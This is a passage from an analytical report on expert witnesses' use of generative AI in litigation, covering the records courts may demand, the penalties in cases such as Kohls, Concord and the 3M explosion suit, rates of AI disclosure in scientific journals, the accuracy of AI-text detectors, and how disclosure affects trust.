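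For a commercial AI model, the source code is probably the least useful item on the *Pickett* list. The code mostly contains instructions for processing billions of numbers set during training, and no expert could work out from those numbers why the model skipped a contract in the time a lawsuit allows. The builder would gain more from a change log, test results and permission to run the same version of the model on his own examples.

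He should also check that any test results come from that version. Upturn, an advocacy group that joined the *Pickett* appeal, pointed out that the TrueAllele version in the case was newer than every validation study the prosecution cited. The engineer could easily have the same problem, since her software may change several times during one case.

The New York court's reasoning would help her less than it helped TrueAllele's developer, because laboratories can prepare known DNA samples to test a program on, but no one can prepare collapsed car parks in the same way. She can, however, measure how well her document search performed in this case, so she has less excuse for not doing so.

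### Cost, confidentiality and trade secrets

The engineer's side has reasonable objections to most of these requests. Cost is the easiest to address. Saving a log takes little work if the tool allows it, and reading a sample of 1,000 documents takes 20 hours at 50 an hour. That is a lot of time for a dispute over a garden wall but very little for one over a collapsed car park. In a small case the judge could allow a smaller sample, but both sides should understand how little it proves. If a sample of 300 rejected documents contains nothing relevant, 1% of all the rejected documents could still be relevant. With 97,000 rejected documents, recall could be as low as 55%.

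Demands for abandoned prompts could also discourage experts from experimenting. A workable compromise is for experts to disclose the prompts they used to select documents or produce figures, but not those that only tried different wording for a paragraph. The Connecticut ruling on filtering prompts would support disclosing the first group. Disclosure will still embarrass some experts whose early searches were clumsy, but that seems acceptable if it shows whether they abandoned a search because it was clumsy or because of what it found.

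Confidentiality is harder to handle because prompts may contain the lawyer's strategy, and the 97,000 rejected documents may include medical records, salaries and plans for other buildings. The owner's lawyers can black out the strategy, and a judge can read disputed passages privately. The owner could let a neutral person draw and read the sample of rejected documents, then give the builder the counts and any relevant documents that aren't privileged. The builder would get his recall estimate without seeing irrelevant private records. But he couldn't look for the contract himself, so he should be able to submit a few searches.

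The supplier isn't part of the lawsuit and has little reason to help, and its system instructions may be commercially valuable trade secrets. But the builder only needs to test them. The supplier could show the instructions to one outside expert under a protective order, or let that expert run the old version on agreed examples. *Caneiro* suggests that the order should require a copy that works, name someone to help with technical problems and set a deadline for reporting them.

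If the supplier refuses, the engineer can still use evidence that doesn't depend on its secrets. She can have someone sample the rejected documents, recalculate the load by hand or read the whole maintenance file. The trade-secret objection is therefore strongest when a conclusion rests on the model alone, which is also when the builder most needs to test that conclusion. The party offering the evidence chose the tool, so it seems fairer for that party to bear the consequences of the refusal than for the builder to face a conclusion he can't examine.

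### The minimum for each use

If the engineer made any substantive use of AI, she should identify the tool and version, any system instructions she or her firm wrote, and the parts of the report that the output affected. The builder also needs the following, subject to any protection for drafts.

| Use of AI | Minimum records | What he can usually do without |
|---|---|---|
| Finding documents | Every prompt that selected documents, the settings, each list returned, access to the full collection or a neutral sample of it, and any recall estimate | Edits to the report, the model's explanation of its choices |
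| Summarising | The source document, the summary and the prompt | Reruns, general accuracy scores |
| Calculating | The inputs and their sources, the script or formula, the output and any figures changed by hand; the prompt too if there is no script | The model's settings, if there is a script that anyone can run |
| Drafting | The expert's notes, the AI's first version and the signed text | Accuracy tests, reruns |
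| Checking the conclusion | The whole conversation, the files supplied, all repeated attempts and a note of what the expert changed | The model's source code |

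## How are the duties enforced?

Opposing parties do most of the enforcement. They notice something odd in an expert's report, ask about it, and take what they find to a judge or jury. At least one plaintiff has lost a lawsuit after her side's expert relied on a chatbot. Nearly all the known cases involve AI output that was wrong or an expert who couldn't explain what the AI did. As of early December 2026, no published ruling seems to have penalised an expert only for failing to disclose AI use that produced correct results.

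### How opponents find out

The easiest method is to look up the citations. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, the Minnesota case about deepfakes, the plaintiffs found that the link to a study the state's expert had cited didn't work. Law360's *Stanford AI Expert Reamed For Erroneous AI-Generated Brief* quotes their motion, in which they asked whether this was a copy-paste error and answered, "It's not. The article doesn't exist." Invented references probably feature in so many of the cases because they are easy to check.

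Other opponents have discovered AI use by asking the expert. *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions To Exclusion* (Dyer, Karim and Park, 2025) reports that in *Khoury v. Intermountain Health Care*, a Utah lawsuit over medical billing, the plaintiffs learned only at their own expert's deposition that he had used ChatGPT to help draft his report. National Law Review's *Vetting Expert Witnesses For Generative AI Reliance Has Become Essential* suggests asking which app the expert used, when and how often, what the prompts were, what data the AI relied on, and whether the expert double-checked the results. It also warns that these questions can backfire, because good answers make the expert look more thorough and some listeners believe that AI is close to perfect. An English opponent would have to use written questions or wait for trial.

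Demands for records reveal the most about how an expert used AI. In the lawsuit against 3M over a factory explosion in Houston, the expert's ChatGPT logs showed instructions that nobody could have inferred from the finished report. The Connecticut order on filtering prompts should make such demands easier in federal court.

An expert's own lawyers are in the best position to find out early whether the expert used AI. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 11 requires lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry before filing a document, and the judge in *Kohls* suggested that this may now include asking witnesses whether they used AI to draft their declarations and how they verified its output.

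### What a detector can prove

AI-text detectors estimate from the wording alone whether a model wrote a passage. Early detectors were dangerously inaccurate. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers, and on average the detectors wrongly labelled 61% of the essays as AI-generated. The best detectors are now much more accurate. In 2025, Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago tested three commercial detectors and an open-source one. They found that one commercial product, Pangram, had near-zero rates of both false positives and false negatives, even on short passages and text altered to evade detection. The open-source detector did much worse.

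Small differences in an AI detector's false-positive rate matter a lot when most reports are honest. Suppose lawyers scan 1,000 expert reports, 200 of them largely written by AI, and the detector correctly flags 90% of those 200.

| Human-written reports wrongly flagged | Correct accusations | False accusations | Share of accusations that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 180 | 40 | 18% |
| 1% | 180 | 8 | 4% |
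| 0.01% | 180 | 0.08 | 0.04% |

Pangram advertises a rate like the one in the last row. Even if that rate holds for engineering reports, which are full of standard phrases, the detector can't identify most of the uses that matter. A perfect detector would still miss the use of AI if the car park engineer had it search the owner's documents and then wrote every word herself. It might also flag a report whose substance was entirely hers because she used AI to smooth the grammar.

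Opponents exposed the AI use in *Kohls*, *Khoury* and the 3M case without needing an AI detector. A detector's score is also machine output, so a party offering it as proof would have to show that the detector is reliable. The score is more useful as a reason to ask the expert a question.

### Invented citations

In *Kohls*, two plaintiffs challenged a Minnesota law against election deepfakes and asked the court to block it while the case continued. The state's attorney general responded with declarations from two professors, including Jeff Hancock, an expert on AI and misinformation who runs Stanford's Social Media Lab. Hancock had used GPT-4o to help draft his declaration. He later explained that he had typed "[cite]" into his notes as a reminder to add references, and that GPT-4o had apparently inserted citations in those places. Two of the cited articles did not exist. A third was real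 but was attributed to the wrong authors, though some accounts describe it as invented too.

The attorney general's office said it had not known about the false citations, apologised and asked to file a corrected version. Judge Laura Provinzino refused. In her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiffs’ Motion to Exclude* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 10 January 2025), she accepted that the mistake was innocent and that Hancock still stood by the substance. But he had signed under penalty of perjury, and she wrote that the false citations "shatter[ed] his credibility". It bothered her that he hadn't checked his references with software, as he normally did for his academic articles. She wrote that she did not fault him for using AI for research.

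The ruling is narrower than often assumed, because the judge excluded Hancock's testimony only for the injunction motion. Evidence rules are looser at that stage, so she considered whether his declaration was competent and credible instead of applying the full *Daubert* test. She did not exclude the other professor's declaration, and the state still defeated the motion.

In *Concord v. Anthropic*, a similar error began with a lawyer. Music publishers were suing Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the two sides disagreed about how large a sample of Claude's conversations Anthropic had to hand over. Anthropic's expert, Ms Chen, submitted a declaration on the statistics. One of its footnotes cited an article with a fictitious title and supposed authors who had never worked together.

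The footnote cited a real article. Dukanovic (2025) explained under penalty of perjury, in *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365*, that an associate at Anthropic's law firm had found the article through Google. Dukanovic, another lawyer at the firm, then gave Claude the link and asked for a properly formatted citation. Claude returned the correct journal, year and link but the wrong title and authors. The firm's manual check corrected the volume and page numbers but missed the errors in the title and authors, although the checkers had opened the article. They also missed two smaller errors introduced during the same formatting.

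Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen called this "a plain and simple AI hallucination" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (2025). She thought it less serious than *Kohls*, because a human had found a real article and the footnote linked to it correctly. But she couldn't see how a human check had missed that the citation gave a completely different title. A standing order also required lead trial counsel to certify that they had personally verified the content, and nobody had. She struck the paragraph that relied on the article and wrote that the episode undermined the credibility of the whole declaration, which was a factor in her decision.

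That decision set the margin of error for estimating something expected in 0.006% of conversations. Anthropic had proposed 25% and the publishers 5%. The usual formula for the sample size is n = z²(1 − p) ÷ (p × e²), where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, p is the expected share and e is the margin of error. Anthropic's figure would have meant handing over about 1.0 million records, and the publishers' about 25.6 million. The judge chose 11.3%, or 5 million records. Both experts accepted that anything from 10% to 25% was statistically valid, so her figure was near the end that favoured the publishers. Nobody can say how much a botched footnote affected her choice, because she also had to weigh the burden on Anthropic against the needs of the case.

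Requiring the expert to disclose AI use might well not have exposed this error. Dukanovic's account doesn't indicate that Chen used Claude to prepare the declaration, and Chen had read the real article. A signed statement from her that she had used no AI could have been true even though the citation was wrong.

The clients did worse in two other cases. The expert report in *Khoury* was apparently full of misquotations and wrong citations. The plaintiffs asked to replace their expert, while the defendants asked the judge to exclude him and award them costs. The judge paused the case in August 2025, and it was dismissed on 30 September, without objection from either side, before anyone ruled on those requests. In 2026, a federal judge in Washington disposed of an Army nurse's claim that Thesis Nootropics had sold supplements tainted with amphetamines. According to Law360's *Bot Errors Doom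 Expert's Credibility In Tainted-Supplement Suit*, the judge concluded that a key expert had destroyed his credibility with false citations from a bot. A court had recently sanctioned the nurse's lawyers for similar errors.

### "0% at fault"

On 24 January 2020, leaking propylene gas exploded at the Watson Grinding factory in Houston, killing three people and damaging or destroying about 200 homes. Residents sued 3M, which had serviced the factory's gas detectors. 3M hired Josh Autenrieth, a mechanical engineer, to say whether that work had met the proper standard of care. Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report* (2026) reports that he charged $475 an hour, or $90,000 in total, for a 30-page report.

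One of the plaintiffs' lawyers noticed a five-page document called a "citation overlay" that read like AI output. The lawyers paused Autenrieth's deposition for three hours while someone gathered his 350 pages of ChatGPT logs. *‘Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault’* (Koebler, 2026) reports from the court records that Autenrieth had asked ChatGPT to "create an exceptional expert witness report defending the standard of care at 3M" and to show that the company was 0% at fault. He had also uploaded pictures of gas detection equipment and asked, "what am I looking at?"

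According to Swift (2026), in *AI prompts in discovery*, the draft came back seventeen minutes after that request. It opened neutrally, saying that the author had been asked to evaluate whether 3M had met the standard of care. It said that dividing up legal fault was a matter for the court, then gave 3M "0% technical causative responsibility". An opponent with only the report would have seen an expert who had considered the question and independently agreed with his client. The prompt shows that he gave ChatGPT the answer before it wrote the analysis.

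Swift points out that experts have presumably always known what their clients wanted to hear, but rarely had to write it down. Autenrieth wrote it down because a chatbot needs explicit instructions. Swift expects the next expert to be more careful, perhaps by asking for five versions and picking the most helpful, which would leave no record of the conclusion the expert wanted. That seems likely, though five drafts with five different conclusions would also be revealing.

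In an ordinary federal case, 3M could have argued that many of these prompts were part of a protected draft. But this case was in Texas state court, and the logs were disclosed in an afternoon.

3M then tried to have its own expert, Autenrieth, disqualified, but the plaintiffs called him to the stand. Their lawyers said ChatGPT had written more than 80% of his report, CBS News reported. According to Irish Legal News' *US*, Autenrieth admitted that ChatGPT had produced most of the report but defended his credentials. Excluding him would have helped 3M, because the jury would never have heard about the prompts.

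On 10 August 2026, the jury found 3M 30% responsible and awarded $61.5 million to 24 plaintiffs, according to Neural IT's *$61.5 Million Verdict in Watson Grinding Explosion Case Puts 3M in Spotlight*. The prompts can't have helped 3M's case, but nobody knows what the verdict would have been without them. Two similar decisions also found 3M partly responsible for the explosion, and this jury still put most of the blame on others. 3M denies responsibility and plans to appeal.

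### An axe, a pin and ChatGPT

Joseph Ferlito was hanging up a splitting maul, a heavy axe for firewood, when its head came off and hit him in the face. He sued the retailer, Harbor Freight Tools. His expert, Mark Lehnert, had decades of experience designing and manufacturing power tools but no engineering degree. Lehnert wrote in his report that glue alone was too weak to hold the head, and that a metal pin through the head and handle would have made the maul safer. After finishing the report, he asked ChatGPT for the best way to attach a hammer head to a handle, and the answer matched his own. He listed ChatGPT among his sources.

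Harbor Freight argued that Lehnert's use of ChatGPT made his opinion unreliable. In *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools USA, Inc* (Brown, 2025), Judge Gary Brown disagreed. He found little risk that ChatGPT had affected Lehnert's judgement, because Lehnert wrote the report before using it and relied on his own experience. Lehnert didn't need to test the design himself, because other mauls on the market already used such a pin. The judge saw no sign of false references. He was more troubled by Lehnert's tendency to exaggerate, such as calling himself an engineer, and told the plaintiff's lawyer to prepare Lehnert better.

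This is the clearest case of open AI use doing no harm, but it doesn't show that the openness protected Lehnert. The judge relied on the order of events and never said that Lehnert deserved credit for listing ChatGPT. An expert who consulted ChatGPT before writing the report could disclose just as much and face a much harder hearing. The evidence for the order of events was also largely Lehnert's own testimony, and a dated log would have been stronger.

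In *Jackson v. Nuvasive*, a Delaware patent case that Dyer and colleagues describe, the judge excluded an expert's testimony in March 2025 even though the expert had disclosed that he based his damages figures on two commercial tools for valuing patents. He couldn't explain how the first, Derwent, calculated its scores, and its machine learning seemed to have named the wrong owner for the patents in the case. He understood the second, IPLytics, which was marketed as AI-powered, but he gave equal weight to each of its inputs without a reason. One input was the number of inventors on a patent, which the judge found a dubious guide to the patent's value.

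### The powers behind each penalty

| Consequence | Main legal basis | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile questions | The ordinary right to question a witness | The 3M case |
| Less weight | The judge's or jury's view of credibility | *Concord* |
| Exclusion | Evidence Rule 702 or Civil Procedure Rule 37 in US federal courts; the power to control evidence in England | *Jackson* |
| Costs | Rule 37; HC142 in Ireland; general costs powers in England | Requested in *Khoury*, with no ruling |
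| Striking out a claim or defence | HC142; Rule 37, mainly after someone disobeys an order | No known case against an expert's client for non-disclosure alone |
| Contempt | Disobeying an order; in England, also a false statement of truth | No known AI case against an expert |
| Loss of fees | The expert's contract | Deloitte's partial refund, for consulting |
| Professional discipline | The licensing body's own rules | No known case over AI in expert evidence |

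Federal courts penalize incomplete disclosure mainly under Rule 37. Rule 37(c)(1) bars a party from using whatever it failed to disclose, unless the omission was justified or harmless. The judge can also tell the jury what happened or order the party to pay the other side's expenses. Judges can strike out a case under this part of the rule, but they rarely do.

That bar would apply to missing search prompts if other judges follow the Connecticut ruling. Suppose the car park engineer leaves her search prompts out of her report, and the builder learns about them a year before trial. He can question her again and run his own search, so a judge may well call the omission harmless and make the owner pay for the extra work. If he learns about them while she is on the stand, it's too late to do either, and exclusion becomes much more likely.

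If the owner disobeys a judge's order to produce the prompts, Rule 37(b) allows tougher penalties. The judge can treat disputed facts as proved, strike out the claim or hold the owner in contempt. Rule 37(e) covers lost logs and other electronic records that a party should have kept, failed to take reasonable steps to keep, and can't replace. The judge may order whatever is necessary to cure the harm. But the judge must find that the party meant to deprive the other side of the log before telling jurors to assume it was damaging or ending the case. Carelessness isn't enough, so an expert who never switched on her chat history is in less danger than one who deleted it after receiving a request.

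Rule 11, which the *Kohls* judge invoked, covers documents that lawyers file. It doesn't apply to discovery. Hancock's declaration was filed with the court, but most expert reports aren't, so lawyers may have no Rule 11 duty to ask whether AI was used in them.

Ireland's practice direction, HC142, sets out its own sanctions. Irish Legal News' *High Court practice direction imposes verification requirement on use of generative AI* reports that failure to comply can lead to an adverse costs order or a struck-out claim, and that lawyers risk referral to the Legal Services Regulatory Authority. The Journal reports that the court may also reject documents or strike out a defence. None of these penalties falls directly on the expert. If the engineer forgets her declaration, the owner pays the costs. Striking out his claim for that alone would be far out of proportion, and a judge would more likely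 send the report back for correction.

English law can hold experts personally responsible. In *Liverpool Victoria v Zafar* (2019), a case that did not involve AI, a doctor revised a medical report at a solicitor's request without examining the patient again. He received a suspended prison sentence for contempt, which the Court of Appeal thought too lenient. The court said that an expert who makes a false statement recklessly is usually almost as much to blame as one who lies. An engineer who signs an AI-written opinion without caring whether it is true therefore risks being held in contempt, though there is little risk for one who honestly forgot to mention a search tool. Clients in England have also been able to sue their own experts for negligence since the Supreme Court's decision in *Jones v Kaney* (2011).

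Whether a client can recover an expert's fees depends mostly on their contract. Plagiarism Today suggests that 3M may have little recourse if its agreement with Autenrieth did not restrict AI use. Recovering $90,000 would matter little beside a $61.5 million verdict, but a clause restricting AI would at least have forced them to discuss its use before he started writing.

Professional discipline applies only to members of regulated professions. A licensing board can investigate an engineer and RICS can investigate a surveyor, but a professor of communication like Hancock holds no professional licence. Brewster's *Egregious Errors in Expert Evidence* begins with Hancock's case and discusses ethical oversight of experts who use generative AI. The risk to an expert's reputation partly makes up for the lack of discipline, since opponents in any later case can bring up a ruling like *Kohls*, but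 it works best on people who testify often.

### What are the courts punishing?

The American expert cases fall into rough groups according to what went wrong.

- **False content:** *Kohls*, *Concord*, *Khoury* and the Thesis Nootropics case all involved bad citations.
- **Analysis the expert couldn't explain:** *Jackson*, and New York's *Matter of Weber*, in which the expert couldn't remember his prompt.
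- **A conclusion fixed in advance:** the 3M case.
- **Silence alone:** none.

*Weber* comes closest to the last group because the judge announced a disclosure duty, but the expert's valuation was also flawed. In the 3M case, the plaintiffs did make use of the fact that the expert had hidden his methods. But he would have fared no better on the stand if he had disclosed on page one that ChatGPT wrote the report after he told it to find 3M blameless.

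The Connecticut judges enforced a disclosure duty without penalising anyone or finding an error in Oreskes's report.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material, which is one place to look for more cases. It had passed 700 decisions worldwide by the end of 2025 and has kept growing. Most of them concern lawyers and people representing themselves, and only a small share concern experts, so the total is a bad guide to how often experts misuse AI. Counting only the expert entries would also be unreliable. A case is included only if a judge writes about the problem and somebody finds the decision, so the database misses cases that settle after an awkward deposition. Because it covers invented material, it could also miss the 3M case, where the main problem was a slanted request. And it can't count an expert who used AI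 without disclosing it and got everything right, because there would be no error for a judge to describe.

The group may therefore be empty more because silence is hard to detect than because of judges' attitudes. Most of the disclosure rules for experts are also new or not yet in force. A judge who does meet a case of pure silence will have to decide what harm it caused. If the AI work was sound, the opponent lost a chance to test it and perhaps some time, which would justify an award of costs but hardly exclusion of the evidence. The judge might reasonably be tougher on an expert who knowingly signed a false declaration denying AI use, because the expert lied to the court, and the quality of the AI's work would be no defence.

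The penalties also tend to fall on the client rather than the expert at fault. The nurse in the Thesis Nootropics case lost her lawsuit after an expert filed false citations, and nothing suggests that she had seen his prompts. Minnesota lost a witness because of a drafting shortcut that its lawyers said they knew nothing about. Costs orders against the expert personally would be fairer, and English judges can make them in serious cases. But an expert who faces that risk may charge more or refuse the work, and the opponent still needs protection from a bad report, whoever is to blame. Clients can reduce the risk by asking the expert about AI use before the report is submitted and getting the answer in writing.

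## Do professionals comply, and how do readers react to a disclosure?

In scientific publishing, most authors who use AI seem not to declare it, even when journals tell them to. In experiments, people usually trust someone less after learning that the person used AI, and even less if a third party reveals it. Almost none of this evidence is about expert witnesses. No court seems to have published a count of AI declarations in expert reports, and Ireland's High Court has required such declarations only since September 2026.

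Scientists' disclosure of AI use is a rough guide to that of expert witnesses. Both sign reports that depend on specialist knowledge, and journals have asked scientists about AI since 2023. But an expert witness may have to sign a statement of truth and faces an opponent who is paid to find faults, which should make her more likely to declare AI use. She also has more reason to keep quiet, because the opponent will use her declaration against her. It is hard to say which effect is stronger.

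### What authors tell journals

*Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues) counts declarations of AI use in manuscripts submitted to 49 BMJ Group medical journals, which made such declarations compulsory in April 2024. *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI* (Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues) does the same for 13 JAMA Network medical journals, which require authors to answer a question about AI. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) covers published engineering articles that disclose AI help with the text. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) examines two computer science conferences, ICLR and EMNLP.

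| Where | Papers examined | Share declaring AI |
|---|---|---|
| JAMA Network | 82,829 submissions, September 2023 to May 2025 | 2.7% overall, rising from 1.6% to 4.2% |
| Engineering journals | Articles published in 2024 and 2025 | 1.1%, then 3.7% |
| BMJ Group | 25,114 submissions, April to November 2024 | 5.7% |
| EMNLP 2025 | 3,216 accepted papers | 40% |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 submissions | 64% |

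AlFayyad and colleagues compare their 5.7% disclosure rate with surveys in which 50% to 76% of researchers said they used AI. The gap is large, though the surveys asked about research in general, so some of those researchers may have had nothing to declare in a particular manuscript.

Computer scientists probably declare AI use more often partly because they use it more and are less embarrassed by it. The form of the request also seems to matter. ICLR encouraged authors to put the declaration in its own section, and most did. In engineering, most declarations appeared in Elsevier publications, where a separate statement is requested. Experts will probably respond more often to a request for a declaration in a fixed place in the report, like the one Irish experts make at the start, than to a general duty to be open.

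The answers may still cover the wrong uses of AI. Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer scientists to rate from 1 to 5 how necessary it was to disclose AI use in 21 research tasks. Generating artificial data scored 4.02, writing or editing code 2.96 and finding relevant literature 2.46. Editing a paper for readability also scored low, yet 96.5% of the ICLR declarations mentioned it. If experts think the same way, the car park engineer will disclose that AI edited her prose but not that she used it for the search that missed the resurfacing contract.

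Respondents also thought disclosure less necessary when a human closely supervised the AI. This is reasonable in principle, but the author decides how close the supervision was, and someone who trusts a tool too much may well misjudge it.

### Do journal policies change anything?

He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, looked at 5,114 leading journals and found that about 70% had a policy on authors' use of AI, nearly always one that allowed it with disclosure. They estimated AI use from word frequencies in 5.2 million papers and found that it grew about as fast in journals with a policy as in those without one. They could search the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023, and only 76 (0.1%) disclosed AI help with the writing. The disclosure rate had reached 0.43% by early 2025, but He and Bu estimated that about 40 papers from that period showed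 signs of AI for each one that disclosed it.

That ratio probably overstates nondisclosure. He and Bu counted disclosures in the methods and acknowledgements sections, but many journals want them just before the references, and some want them on the submission form. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, points out that many journals also exempt grammar and spelling checks. Word frequencies can't show whether AI only did an exempt check or wrote the paragraph.

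Two-thirds of the 76 papers appeared in journals with an AI policy. About 70% of journals had one, so this is roughly the share we would expect if policies had no effect on disclosure. The sample is very small, journals differ in size and some policies were new, so this is only weak evidence that an unenforced rule in the instructions to authors achieves little. Court rules may work better because the opposing side can ask the expert whether she followed them.

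### Detected use and declared use

The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) requires authors to disclose AI use and has compared their disclosures with a detector's results. For *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale ran 46,500 abstracts submitted to the AACR's ten journals from 2021 to 2024 through a detector, which flagged 23% of those from 2024. According to the Nature report quoted in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025), fewer than 25% of authors disclosed AI use. That percentage could be of all authors or only of those who used AI, which would be very different results.

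In the first half of 2025, the detector flagged 36% of 7,177 abstracts, while authors declared AI use in 9% of all submissions. Even if the detector flagged every submission that had a declaration, three-quarters of the flagged submissions had none.

How far can such comparisons be trusted? Let u be the true share of papers with AI text, s the share of those papers that the detector catches, and f the share of human-written papers that it wrongly flags. Then:

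- Share flagged = s × u + f × (1 − u)
- True share, u = (share flagged − f) ÷ (s − f)

Evanko and Di Natale could measure the false positive rate, f, fairly well from abstracts submitted before ChatGPT's release. The detector flagged 40 of 18,467 (0.22%). They had no similar way to measure s, the share of abstracts containing AI text that the detector catches. If it catches all of them, 22.8% of the 2024 abstracts contained AI text. If it catches only 40%, the true share is 57%, and far more authors failed to disclose AI use than the detector found.

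The 40% figure is real, but it comes from a different detector. Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, tested 7,251 articles from the journal JAMA Network Open. Fifteen acknowledged AI help with the writing, and the detector flagged six of them. Some of the other nine may have contained too little AI-generated text to reach the detector's threshold of 10%.

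False flags distort the estimate in the opposite direction, because they count people who didn't use AI as having failed to disclose it. The same detector flagged 195 articles, of which only six (3%) disclosed AI use. But it also flagged 2.2% of articles in one month before AI writing tools became popular. If it made mistakes at that rate throughout, nearly 160 of the 195 flags were wrong, and about one in six of the remaining articles disclosed AI use. The AACR's false-flag rate was so low that false flags can't explain much of its gap between detected and disclosed use.

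A declaration can also fail to reach readers. Perlis and colleagues found that authors declared AI use in 4.1% of manuscripts submitted to JAMA Network Open, but Wolfrath and colleagues found it mentioned in only 0.2% of the published articles they examined. The two groups counted different uses over different periods, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, but a twentyfold gap suggests that many declarations reach the editor but aren't published. Similarly, if an engineer tells her solicitor that she used AI and assumes he will tell the court, the court may never find out.

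Surveys can estimate undisclosed AI use without relying on detectors. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* describes a Nature survey of 5,000 researchers in which 17% of mid-career researchers admitted having used AI to write a section of a paper without disclosing it. Another 47% had not done so but were willing to. Some respondents probably didn't admit to it, so the true share is more likely above 17% than below it. Asking expert witnesses a similar question anonymously would be cheap, and more informative than asking only whether they use AI (about 20% of Bond Solon's respondents did).

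### What disclosure does to trust

*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which more than 5,000 people judged someone's trustworthiness, with or without being told that AI had been used. Ober (2025) gives some of the results in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Students trusted a professor who used AI for grading 16% less. Investors trusted a firm 18% less if its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less.

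Trust still fell when the researchers softened the disclosure, for example by saying that AI had only proofread the text or that a human had reviewed the output. It also fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and even among people who often used AI themselves. It fell most when someone else exposed the AI use. People who disclosed were therefore trusted more than those who were exposed, but less than those whose AI use went undetected.

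The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025) reports that the participants included legal analysts, so the results are somewhat relevant to lawyers choosing an expert. People given a brief description of a stranger have little to judge by except the AI use. A judge reads a whole report, hears the expert answer questions and often hears another expert disagree, so the loss of trust could easily be smaller in court.

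*The Disclosure Dilemma*, by Long, Oyewole and colleagues, compared early disclosure with later discovery more directly. The researchers showed 1,500 American adults four posts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on topics such as hearing loss. One group saw no mention of AI, a second saw a denial that AI was used, a third saw a label saying that AI had edited the posts, and a fourth saw a label saying that AI had generated them. A fifth group was told only at the end that AI had generated them. As far as the researchers knew, humans had made all the posts, so any difference between the groups came from the labeling.

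The early label made the posts less credible, and people retained 17% less of the information. The late revelation did more damage to the CDC's own trustworthiness and made it seem less transparent. Without a label, people didn't suspect AI. The loss of learning is worrying for technical evidence, since a declaration on page one might lead a juror to pay less attention to the calculation on page twelve. (A juror sitting through a trial has more reason to concentrate than someone scrolling past a post about strep throat.)

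Other results are more favorable to disclosure. Mohapatra and Pruthi describe a 2026 experiment in which disclosure increased trust in research summaries, because readers otherwise speculated about where the text had come from. Readers rated summaries written by a human and edited by AI as the clearest, and those written entirely by AI lowest for quality and trust. Long and colleagues cite a study of news headlines in which the penalty disappeared once readers learned that AI had played only a limited part. That conflicts with Schilke and Reimann, who found that softer wording did not reduce the penalty. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins also found a penalty for text that AI had only assisted with, in a study of 547 participants.

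The most likely explanation is that readers penalise what they imagine AI did. Describing how AI was used can help if they had imagined something worse, but it does little for readers who think the person should have done the work unaided. This favours specific declarations by experts, although even "AI searched the documents and I read the results" will probably make some readers think less of the work.

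### Jurors, judges and editors

None of these experiments tested an expert report. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) comes closer by having 199 Americans act as jurors, but they were deciding who was at fault for harm involving an AI system. About a third put some of the blame on the AI. After learning that it was not a legal person and couldn't bear fault, they often shifted that blame to the victim or the AI's user. Jurors might likewise blame an expert for her software's mistakes, but the experiment doesn't show whether they would believe her less when the software was right.

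A suitable experiment would give mock jurors the same engineering report in three versions. In one, the engineer doesn't mention using AI. In another she discloses it, and in the third the opposing lawyer reveals it. Half the reports should contain a serious error, because disclosure is much more useful if it makes jurors distrust the faulty part rather than the whole report. Judges might react differently, because they have more practice at separating a witness's method from her manner. In *Ferlito*, the case about the splitting maul, the judge accepted an expert who had openly used ChatGPT.

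Evanko and Di Natale found that the AACR's journals rejected manuscripts with AI-generated text more often before peer review. A detector flagged the text, and most of the flagged authors had probably not disclosed any AI use, so the finding is poor evidence of how editors react to disclosure. The Scholarly Kitchen's *How the AI Debate Has Changed in Just a Few Short Years* (2025) nevertheless interprets it as bias against "stated AI usage". Editors may instead have rejected these manuscripts more often because they disliked the prose, or because researchers with weaker papers use AI more.

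### When disclosure makes advice worse

Concerns about disclosure are older than generative AI. In an experiment reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this conflict of interest, they exaggerated more, and their listeners discounted the advice by too little.

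For example, suppose a repair is worth £100,000, and an adviser who wants a low figure says £90,000. If the client believes him, she ends up £10,000 short. Now suppose he has to disclose his interest. He expects her to adjust for it, so he says £75,000. She adds only £10,000 and arrives at £85,000, so she ends up £15,000 short, £5,000 more than if he had disclosed nothing.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) tested two reasons for this in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. One is strategic exaggeration, as in the example. The other is moral licensing, where an adviser feels freer to give slanted advice after warning the listener.

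Disclosure makes advisers more biased in some settings, but far from all. In Sunita Sah's 2019 replication of Cain and colleagues' work, advisers on house prices again became more biased after disclosing. Sah found that disclosure had little or no effect on how listeners adjusted their estimates, but concluded from the original and new data combined that it left them worse off financially. However, *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal* (Sah and Feiler, 2020) lists three experiments in which disclosure improved the advice, and another study of financial advice found no sign of licensing.

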